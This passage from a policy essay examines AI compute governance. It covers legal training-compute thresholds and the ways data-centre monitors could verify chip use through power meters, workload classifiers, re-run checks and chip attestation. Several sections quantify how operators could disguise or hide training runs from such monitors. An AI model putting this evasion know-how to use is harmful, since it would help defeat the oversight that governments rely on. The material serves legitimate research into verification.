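| Does the danger depend on chips? | Yes, on tens of thousands of them | Only for large-scale use, since a few servers can run one copy |
| Can most civilian users do without them? | Yes, because few organisations train such models | No, because every user has to own or rent some |
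| Can outsiders see them? | Mostly, because there are few factories and the data centres are large | Hardly, because a few servers fit in an ordinary office |
| Can outsiders detect misuse in time? | Possibly, because building up a large stock of chips takes months | Rarely, because someone can copy the weights in hours |
| Will the answers stay the same? | Only while few companies can make advanced chips | No, because running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper |

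The first column depends on being able to single out the largest training runs, and a threshold for them has problems of its own.

Chips do worse than enrichment on the last test. Better centrifuges do not reduce the separative work that a bomb's uranium requires, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as algorithms improve, and chips also get cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

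Sastry and colleagues therefore expect controls on chips to delay people from getting a dangerous capability, not prevent it. They advise societies to use the extra time, and the most powerful chips, to build defences before the capability spreads.

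## Can very large training runs be singled out?

Lawmakers trying to single out a dangerous step in AI have mostly chosen the very large training run, because few organisations use tens of thousands of chips on one model. The run also takes weeks of electricity, and it happens before there is a model to sell, steal or misuse. A government that knew about the run could ask questions while the developer could still stop.

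The developer can also tell before training ends that a model will cross a legal threshold. According to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory paragraph reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, this is because training takes a lot of planning and companies set compute aside at the start.

### How long a large run takes

If 100,000 chips each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and average 35 per cent of that peak, together they perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

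The 35 per cent is the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. At the bottom, 15 per cent, the same run takes 77 days. They also assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. The table uses 35 per cent throughout and adds a cluster of 5,000 chips, about as many as the smugglers in the American court case obtained.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 5,000 chips | Cost of chip time |
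|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 66 days | $12–24 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | 22 months | $120–240 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 months | 18 years | $1.2–2.4 billion |

A modest cluster that uses no more electricity than a factory can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer needs either a conspicuous site or a long time. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's strongest models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing a run of that size in three months would take about 370,000 of these chips, or fewer faster ones. Developers can also spread one run across several sites, so even a very large run need not occupy one enormous building.

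### What crossing a threshold triggers

Four laws now impose duties based on training compute, and the EU's threshold is the lowest. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as amended to July 2026), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue against that classification. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold the same way, using criteria such as its number of users and the tools it can operate.

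California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Each state counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Each also sets stricter rules for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

| Law | Line | Main duties | Timing |
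|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
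| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Disclosure from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

The comparison of the state laws relies on the laws' texts and a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

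None of these laws limits the size of a training run or requires a developer to ask permission for one. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come closest, because both forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statements mostly cover who owns the company and whom to call, and they do not describe the planned run. Developers renew them every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must give the IAEA the design of a plant before any nuclear material arrives.

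*California SB 53* (2025) can apply before a training run ends, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's compute threshold. But most of the duties arise when the developer releases a model, uses it internally or has an accident with it.

In the three states, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the lowest cost estimate above for a 10²⁶ run. The EU can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

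The United States has no federal compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme and left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. It also notes that the state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer.

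### The case for a rough filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the best-known defence of compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with a model's abilities and the risks it may pose. It is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Testing the model's abilities would be a better guide to danger, but that can't be done before the model exists.

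They wanted the threshold only as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and the results should decide which precautions are necessary. On this view, flagging a harmless model is tolerable because its developer only has to fill in forms and run some tests, but missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody examines it.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds the same year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she thought the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, to write into law, which made hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

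Both wrote before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before answering, so they use more compute on each question. Much of the technical news since then has supported Hooker's view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until then, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

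However, Epoch AI expected the growth to resume with GPT-6, and the leading models did keep growing, to around 10²⁷ FLOP. The size of a training run is still a good way to identify the developers at the frontier, though it has become a worse way to predict what a particular model can do. Legislators mostly wanted to identify those developers, which may be why three states adopted the 10²⁶ threshold after reasoning models had arrived.

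### Better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

If that pace had continued, the compute needed to train an equally good model would have fallen by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 23, over three years. A model as good as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023 would now take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's line. The estimate has a wide range, from halving every 14 months, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁵, to halving every five months, which gives 7 × 10²³. All three results are below the line that the American states use. The estimate also leaves out most of the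 gains from reasoning models, which came later.

More companies can afford a training run of any given size each year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026.

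Models below a fixed compute threshold become more dangerous over time, while those above it become more ordinary, and no single threshold solves both problems. Raising it keeps the focus on the leading companies but lets more capable models fall below it, while lowering it captures those models and many others.

The EU already faces this problem. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason, which alone would mean lowering the number. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says updates are meant to keep the threshold able to "single out the most advanced models", which would mean raising it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU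 governments had asked for an update, and the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, but the July text still has the old figure.

American politicians are having the same argument. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, saying it would burden small developers and so help the rich laboratories. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues more generally that a broad definition regulates fairly harmless models.

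Regulators could correct for efficiency by measuring "effective compute", an alternative that Heim and Koessler discuss. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as a reference method, each FLOP counts as four. To work out that multiplier, someone has to know the developer's methods in detail or compare the finished model with others. The methods are the secrets that companies most want to keep, and the comparison is possible only after the run is over.

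### Post-training counts, but FLOP undercount it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning (post-training that uses rewards) and the compute used to generate answers have become more important. All four laws count reinforcement learning in principle.

Rules for declaring training runs count compute in FLOP, but reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. While the model generates its trial answers, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose utilisation falls to 5 per cent, a figure within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. Then 100,000 chips working for 33 days perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of the 10²⁶ they would perform in pretraining. The developer would have only a seventh as much compute to declare for the same chips, time and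 cost.

People can also fine-tune, or further train, a model that someone else developed. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that is under 10²⁴ FLOP, which 5,000 chips could finish in about a week. On a plain reading, California's law does not make the fine-tuner a frontier developer, because it covers only people who used or meant to use the full quantity of compute. A group that downloaded a large open-weight model and trained it to write malware would therefore have none of the original developer's duties.

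### Spending compute on the answer instead

A developer can also improve a model's performance without further training, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best one. In *MIRI's Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, an ordinary model would have needed ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

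In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that if more compute at the time of use makes a model stronger, a model trained below the threshold can become as capable as one above it. A regulator could add the compute used for inference to the total, but then the same model could fall below or above the threshold depending on how each customer used it. Ord tentatively suggested a second, lower threshold for some systems.

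*Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction may be too high, since it is ten times the gain that MIRI reports. The paper also points out that no existing threshold attaches any duty to inference.

Ord notes that performance often levels off as a developer adds inference, and that getting past such a plateau takes a lot of research. A developer who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. On one test of abstract puzzles, though, OpenAI's results kept improving across a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute.

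Later in 2025, Ord restated the argument more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that inference could "potentially undermine" the thresholds and that much depends on where developers use it. If they use it inside the laboratory, as part of training, the effect on governance is ambiguous. Using it to answer customers' questions weakens the thresholds most, but also makes open-weight models somewhat less worrying, because a person with a copy of the weights and few chips cannot get the best out of them. Heavy inference therefore makes the danger depend somewhat less on the training run and more on the stock of chips.

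### Most research compute lies outside the final run

Regulators who monitor only final training runs miss most of the computing work that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. It based the estimate on press reports of the company's bills and on the likely cost of training each released model.

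A threshold applies to each model separately, so a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP do not count as one run of 10²⁶. Suppose a final run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP takes a tenth of the research budget, and the experiments use their chips half as efficiently. The experiments then total about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer might not have to declare any of it. A recital to the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data for a model, but not the experiments that taught developers how to build it.

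This matters because the experiments produce knowledge that other people can use. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. They found mixed evidence that this happens. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a company that could skip some experiments, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI, so the size of the saving is still unknown.

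An AI developer who has already run many small experiments may need a much smaller final training run. By contrast, an engineer who runs a hundred small centrifuge tests learns a lot but still has to do all the separative work to make a bomb's worth of uranium.

Budgets for experiments are probably growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it budgeted for 2025. Some of that compute will serve customers, but a company with so many chips can do a great deal of research without starting a training run large enough to exceed a threshold.

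### Does size track danger?

A company training an office assistant and a state training a system for cyberattacks would both need a large run to get the best model available. They would buy the same chips, use much the same text for pretraining, and cross 10²⁶ FLOP at the same point. For most of the run, there might be no difference for an inspector to find.

A compute threshold therefore singles out frontier development as a whole. This group is much smaller than "everyone who uses AI", and most of the companies in it are commercial. The state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But they define a frontier model only by its generality and compute, and leave its developer to assess afterwards whether it could cause that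 sort of harm.

Singling out very large training runs misses some dangerous models, such as small biological models, for which the 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

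The revenue test in the state laws answers part of Sacks's objection by sparing small companies, but revenue has even less to do with danger than compute does. Under California's law, a well-funded start-up with no sales could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents.

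*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to define the frontier by performance instead, counting any model or system that is within a year of the best on a broad set of tests of general ability. That threshold would rise automatically as the best systems improve, and it would cover models that reach it through better algorithms or long reasoning. But developers could not be sure before training whether a model would be covered, and outsiders could not check without access to the model.

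California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model. The department has to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three favour a compute threshold. The definition is also meant to keep applying to the actual frontier, which favours a performance test. A sensible compromise would be to keep the compute threshold before and during training, and to add a performance test at release for models trained with less compute than the threshold.

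### Large runs against the five tests

Large runs do best on the second test, which is whether most civilian users can do without the step. A hospital or a bank can rent a finished model as easily as a power company can buy enriched fuel, and almost nobody needs to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule on such runs would restrict very few organisations, but those organisations supply models to everyone else.

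The first test is whether the danger depends on the step, and the answer changes with time. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability will probably need a very large run. Later developers can get by with less compute by using better algorithms, a copy of the weights, or the first model's outputs. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. A control on large runs could therefore gain months, which might matter a lot if governments used them.

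Outsiders can see the sites where the largest training runs take place, but they rely on the developer to report how many FLOP a run used. Checking that nobody is hiding a run is a separate problem of monitoring inside the data centre. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even the site may be hard to notice.

Large training runs are harder to detect in time than their length suggests. A developer with enough chips to finish 10²⁷ FLOP in three months could finish 10²⁶ in about nine days. The capacity a company builds for its ordinary business shortens its breakout time, as with an enrichment plant that has been making reactor fuel. Inspectors who came once a month could miss a 10²⁶ run. An unfinished model also works, though less well, so a developer who stops early on a regulator's orders still has a usable model.

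The fifth test is stability, and large training runs do much worse on it than enrichment. Better centrifuges will not make 4.5 per cent uranium explode. But a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP now can do things that one trained with the same compute in 2023 could not, so whoever sets the threshold has to keep estimating how much more the same compute can do.

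## Can a monitor tell what a data centre is being used for?

A monitor at an AI data centre could try to establish how much computing the chips did, what kind of work it was, and what the work was for. Legal thresholds for training runs depend on the amount of computing. The kind of work could be training a model, running one, or something unrelated to AI, such as forecasting the weather. A model for designing medicines differs from one for designing nerve agents in its purpose, and only the purpose corresponds to the nuclear distinction between peaceful and weapons use.

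A monitor needs progressively more access to determine the amount, kind and purpose of a data centre's computing. To put an upper limit on the amount, it only needs to know how many chips there are and how long they ran. To identify the kind of work, it needs the operator's records or sensors on the power supply. To establish the purpose, somebody has to examine the code, the data and the finished model.

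Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, concluded that the billing and technical records cloud companies already hold would probably let them measure how much compute a customer used and recognise a large training run. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, a company could not check what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Relying on these records also assumes that the cloud company is honest, and under an agreement between rival states, it might be helping its own government to cheat.

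### Four checks and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is concerned with work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Operators would declare their chips and what they used them for, using technology that lets a monitor test the declarations without reading the secrets in them. The monitor would then have four things to check:

1. The declared work took place as described.
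2. The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a hidden site, or a large collection of chips scattered over many small ones.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. The check for hidden sites depends on finding chips, and power use is only a rough guide to where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 advanced chips draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other industrial users.

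*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | States could probably hack existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
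| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations safely | A small, loyal group might keep a secret |
| Interviews | Monitors question employees and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another, as they do now | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

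The monitoring layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up. They work best when many people would know about a violation, and large AI models have had many contributors. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to report a violation.

### Balancing the accounts

Compute accounting resembles the material balance that inspectors draw up at a nuclear plant. The monitor estimates how much computing the chips did and subtracts what the declared jobs needed:

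unaccounted compute = total compute − compute needed for declared jobs

A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and averaging 35 per cent of that peak, performs about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the declared jobs account for 97 per cent of this, the remaining 3 per cent is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk but only a third of the threshold in the American state laws.

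The formula for the detectable loss at a reprocessing plant, 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput, shows roughly how accurate a data centre's compute accounts would have to be. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent, which the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, a monitor could reliably detect a loss of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Detecting a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require an uncertainty below 0.3 per cent, close to the standard for enrichment plants, while 2.7 per cent would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

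Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium, but a monitor has no direct way to measure a data centre's total compute. The number of chips and their peak speed set a maximum, which is 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year for the example site. The actual total also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. At the example site, one percentage point of utilisation equals 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. A monitor who believed that the chips averaged 35 per cent when they averaged 36 would miss about as much compute as the 3 per cent above.

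The same working paper proposes three ways around this. One is to compare the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared jobs should have taken. At 35 per cent utilisation, the example site needs 33 days for a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the monitor assumed 30 per cent, it would allow nearly 39 days, and the operator could use the spare five and a half days for another 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The monitor should therefore assume that operators are efficient, but this can make honest operators look as if they are hiding work. If it assumed 40 per cent, it would expect the run to take 29 days, and an honest operator at 35 per cent would seem to have four days unaccounted for.

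A monitor could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. During training, chips often repeat a calculation instead of fetching the stored result, so they perform more operations than the model requires. The monitor would have to set a limit on how much repetition it accepts.

The remaining option is to check that each chip's moment-by-moment power use resembles that of the declared job. The monitor then needs to recognise different kinds of work, but does not need to know the exact number of operations.

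### What a power meter can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how well a monitor with an accurate electricity meter can estimate the amount of computing when the operator is trying to hide extra work. Every operation uses energy, but how much depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, so the same electricity use is consistent with very different amounts of computing.

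In the worst case calculated for Nvidia A100 chips, the meter readings could not exclude a hidden workload 1.16 times as large as the most the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. This is an upper limit, and an operator might not be able to achieve all the conditions it assumes at once. But a schedule designed to use the same energy as the declared work still hid a workload at least 0.41 times that full-speed maximum.

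The fraction fell to 0.059 when the monitor had the most help, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the conditions it had observed. If that figure also applied to the example site, the monitor could not rule out about 1.9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, nearly twice the American threshold. At a site with 5,000 chips, the same fraction would be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Compute accounting therefore has the same problem as plutonium accounting at Rokkasho, where a fixed percentage error covers more material as the plant gets bigger.

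*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. Such agreements will become less useful as dangerous abilities take less compute to train.

### Recognising training

A monitor who cannot precisely measure the total amount of computation may still be able to recognise the kind of work being done. During training, a chip regularly pauses its other calculations to update the model's weights. The speed of its memory limits how fast it can do this, and its power use changes during the update. A chip that is only using a model to answer questions does not make these updates.

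Researchers have tried to identify a chip's workload using readings from inside the chip and probes outside it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on 1,404 runs across nine models of chip. It distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, of a type absent from its training data, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. An operator who controls the chip's software could falsify the readings, so the method also needs protection against tampering.

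A probe that the monitor owns avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent of the time for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

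These classifiers learn to recognise forbidden work, so they may miss work that is disguised in a new way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested recording permitted work instead. An inspector would get temporary access to the code, record the chip's power use while it ran, and later raise an alarm whenever the readings looked different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training.

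The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. If the inspector leaves out a permitted job, the monitor may raise constant alarms, and the inspector will notice the mistake. But if the operator gets training into the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. The inspector can catch some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not catch them all.

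At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is only a rough guess, because it comes from a single alarm. Monitors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once.

One power meter for a whole site would be much cheaper to install than a meter for every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise the researchers found escaped a full day of monitoring in 13 per cent of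 runs, but in small experiments it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model equally well. The power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

The classification results are better than sceptics might have expected, but they mostly show only whether a chip is updating weights. Developers also use inference as part of training, so a monitor who correctly labelled every hour as training or inference could still misunderstand what the site was producing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to complete any of the four checks.

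### Running the declared work again

Classification cannot show that an operator trained the particular model it declared. A monitor could check this by repeating some of the training. The operator would save the code and data, along with copies of the model at intervals during training. The monitor would choose some of these intervals at random and run them again in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the operator had probably done that part of the training as declared.

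Random sampling works well here because the number of checks does not depend on the size of the site. If a share p of the declared records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if 0.1 per cent of the records were false. At the example site, 10²⁵ FLOP is about 0.9 per cent of a year's compute, so if the records covered equal amounts of work, about 330 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if that much work were falsely recorded. Sampling can only test records that exist, so a monitor still needs compute accounting to find work that the operator left out.

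As Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Hawkeye*, even a correct calculation may not match exactly when a monitor repeats it. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a data centre, the order can depend on how many users' requests the chip handles together. If the monitor accepts approximate matches, the operator has some room to hide things within the allowed difference.

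*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. On unmodified open-source software, inference gave identical results whenever the chip model, software and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same, except in a few routines for models stored in compressed form. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicted every digit of several Nvidia chips' calculations without using those chips. An operator would therefore only have to record its settings and the number of simultaneous requests, and the monitor could demand an exact match.

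*DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical comparison will remain necessary where companies use many different chips and programs. Cankaya's method might reduce that need, but it was tested on inference, and a monitor checking large training runs would have to repeat training too.

The main obstacle is that repeating the work requires the code and the weights, which are what a developer least wants an inspector to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

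Network taps could make the declared records harder to falsify. The recording device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would log a hash of all data entering or leaving a site. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them. A monitor could later ask for the data behind any hash and re-run the work. The device would not stop hidden computing, but it would make the results difficult to send out through the network. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

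### Records signed by the chip

The most direct method is attestation, in which the chip produces evidence about its own work. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software records which code and data the chip used and which model it produced, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. Anyone can check the signature, so the operator cannot alter the record afterwards without detection.

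A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing that data to each other. A developer could supply its model and a monitor could supply test questions, and both would see only the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

Attestation could in principle cover the amount of compute, the kind of work and much of its content, without the guesswork of measuring from outside. But the monitor has to trust a chip that the other side owns and may have made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023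 would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Nvidia has sold many more since.

### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines its ratings with the work above.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Amount of compute, and roughly what kind of work | Usable now, if the company is honest |
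| Power meter for a whole site | Rough amount | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Training, inference or other work | Usable now with cooperative operators. Tests against disguised work have used small systems or simulated data |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared job took place | Exact matching demonstrated for inference, but both sides would need to trust the data centre |
| Network taps on a whole site | What entered and left | A design |
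| Meters built into chips | Amount of compute | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread |
| Records signed by chips | Almost everything about a job | Limited versions exist, but states could probably break them |

Simpler measures could be used sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates counting the chips in a known data centre as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out as highly feasible within two. Most of the other approaches it covers need years of research first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed on whether hardware could ever verify compliance between rival states. Their views ranged from it being achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

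That disagreement is partly about what counts as success. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment has to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, but need not prevent it. This standard is sensible where inspectors can visit regularly, but it is little help at a site they cannot enter.

### What the work was for

None of the power measurements can show what the work is for. A classifier would correctly label runs for an office assistant and a cyberattack system as training, because both perform the same kinds of arithmetic.

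Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here, because even a trace of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is evidence of a purpose other than power generation. The amount of compute in a data centre, however large, is not similar evidence of a dangerous use.

The UN board lists an AI system's use in a particular industry, such as health care, finance or the military, among the things monitors might verify. It also notes that power meters added to existing chips cannot verify anything about the computation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead proposes testing the declared models, data and code, for instance by searching the training data for prohibited biological sequences. Confidential computing could limit the result to a pass or a fail. But a test can show only what a model can do, and an army and a software company might want the same ability for different reasons.

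More sensitive instruments might reveal more about the content of the work, but they would also expose secrets that could help a rival steal a model or read its users' messages. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct what users had typed.

These limits affect what governments could sensibly promise one another. Enforcing a ban on undeclared training runs above a set size would require accurate accounts and a reliable way to recognise training. Enforcing a ban on military models would also require monitors to examine the data and test the models, and governments would first have to agree on what makes a model military.

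## Can chips be built that run AI models but cannot train them?

Governments could make some chips bad at training, because monitors struggle to establish what general-purpose chips are doing. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research points out, so a state that claims only to be running models has to prove it. If the chips that serve customers could not train models, unrestricted chips could be kept at a few closely watched sites. This would deliberately separate training from running models, much as scientists in 1946 hoped to separate dangerous nuclear activities from safe ones by denaturing nuclear fuel.

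### Why training needs faster links

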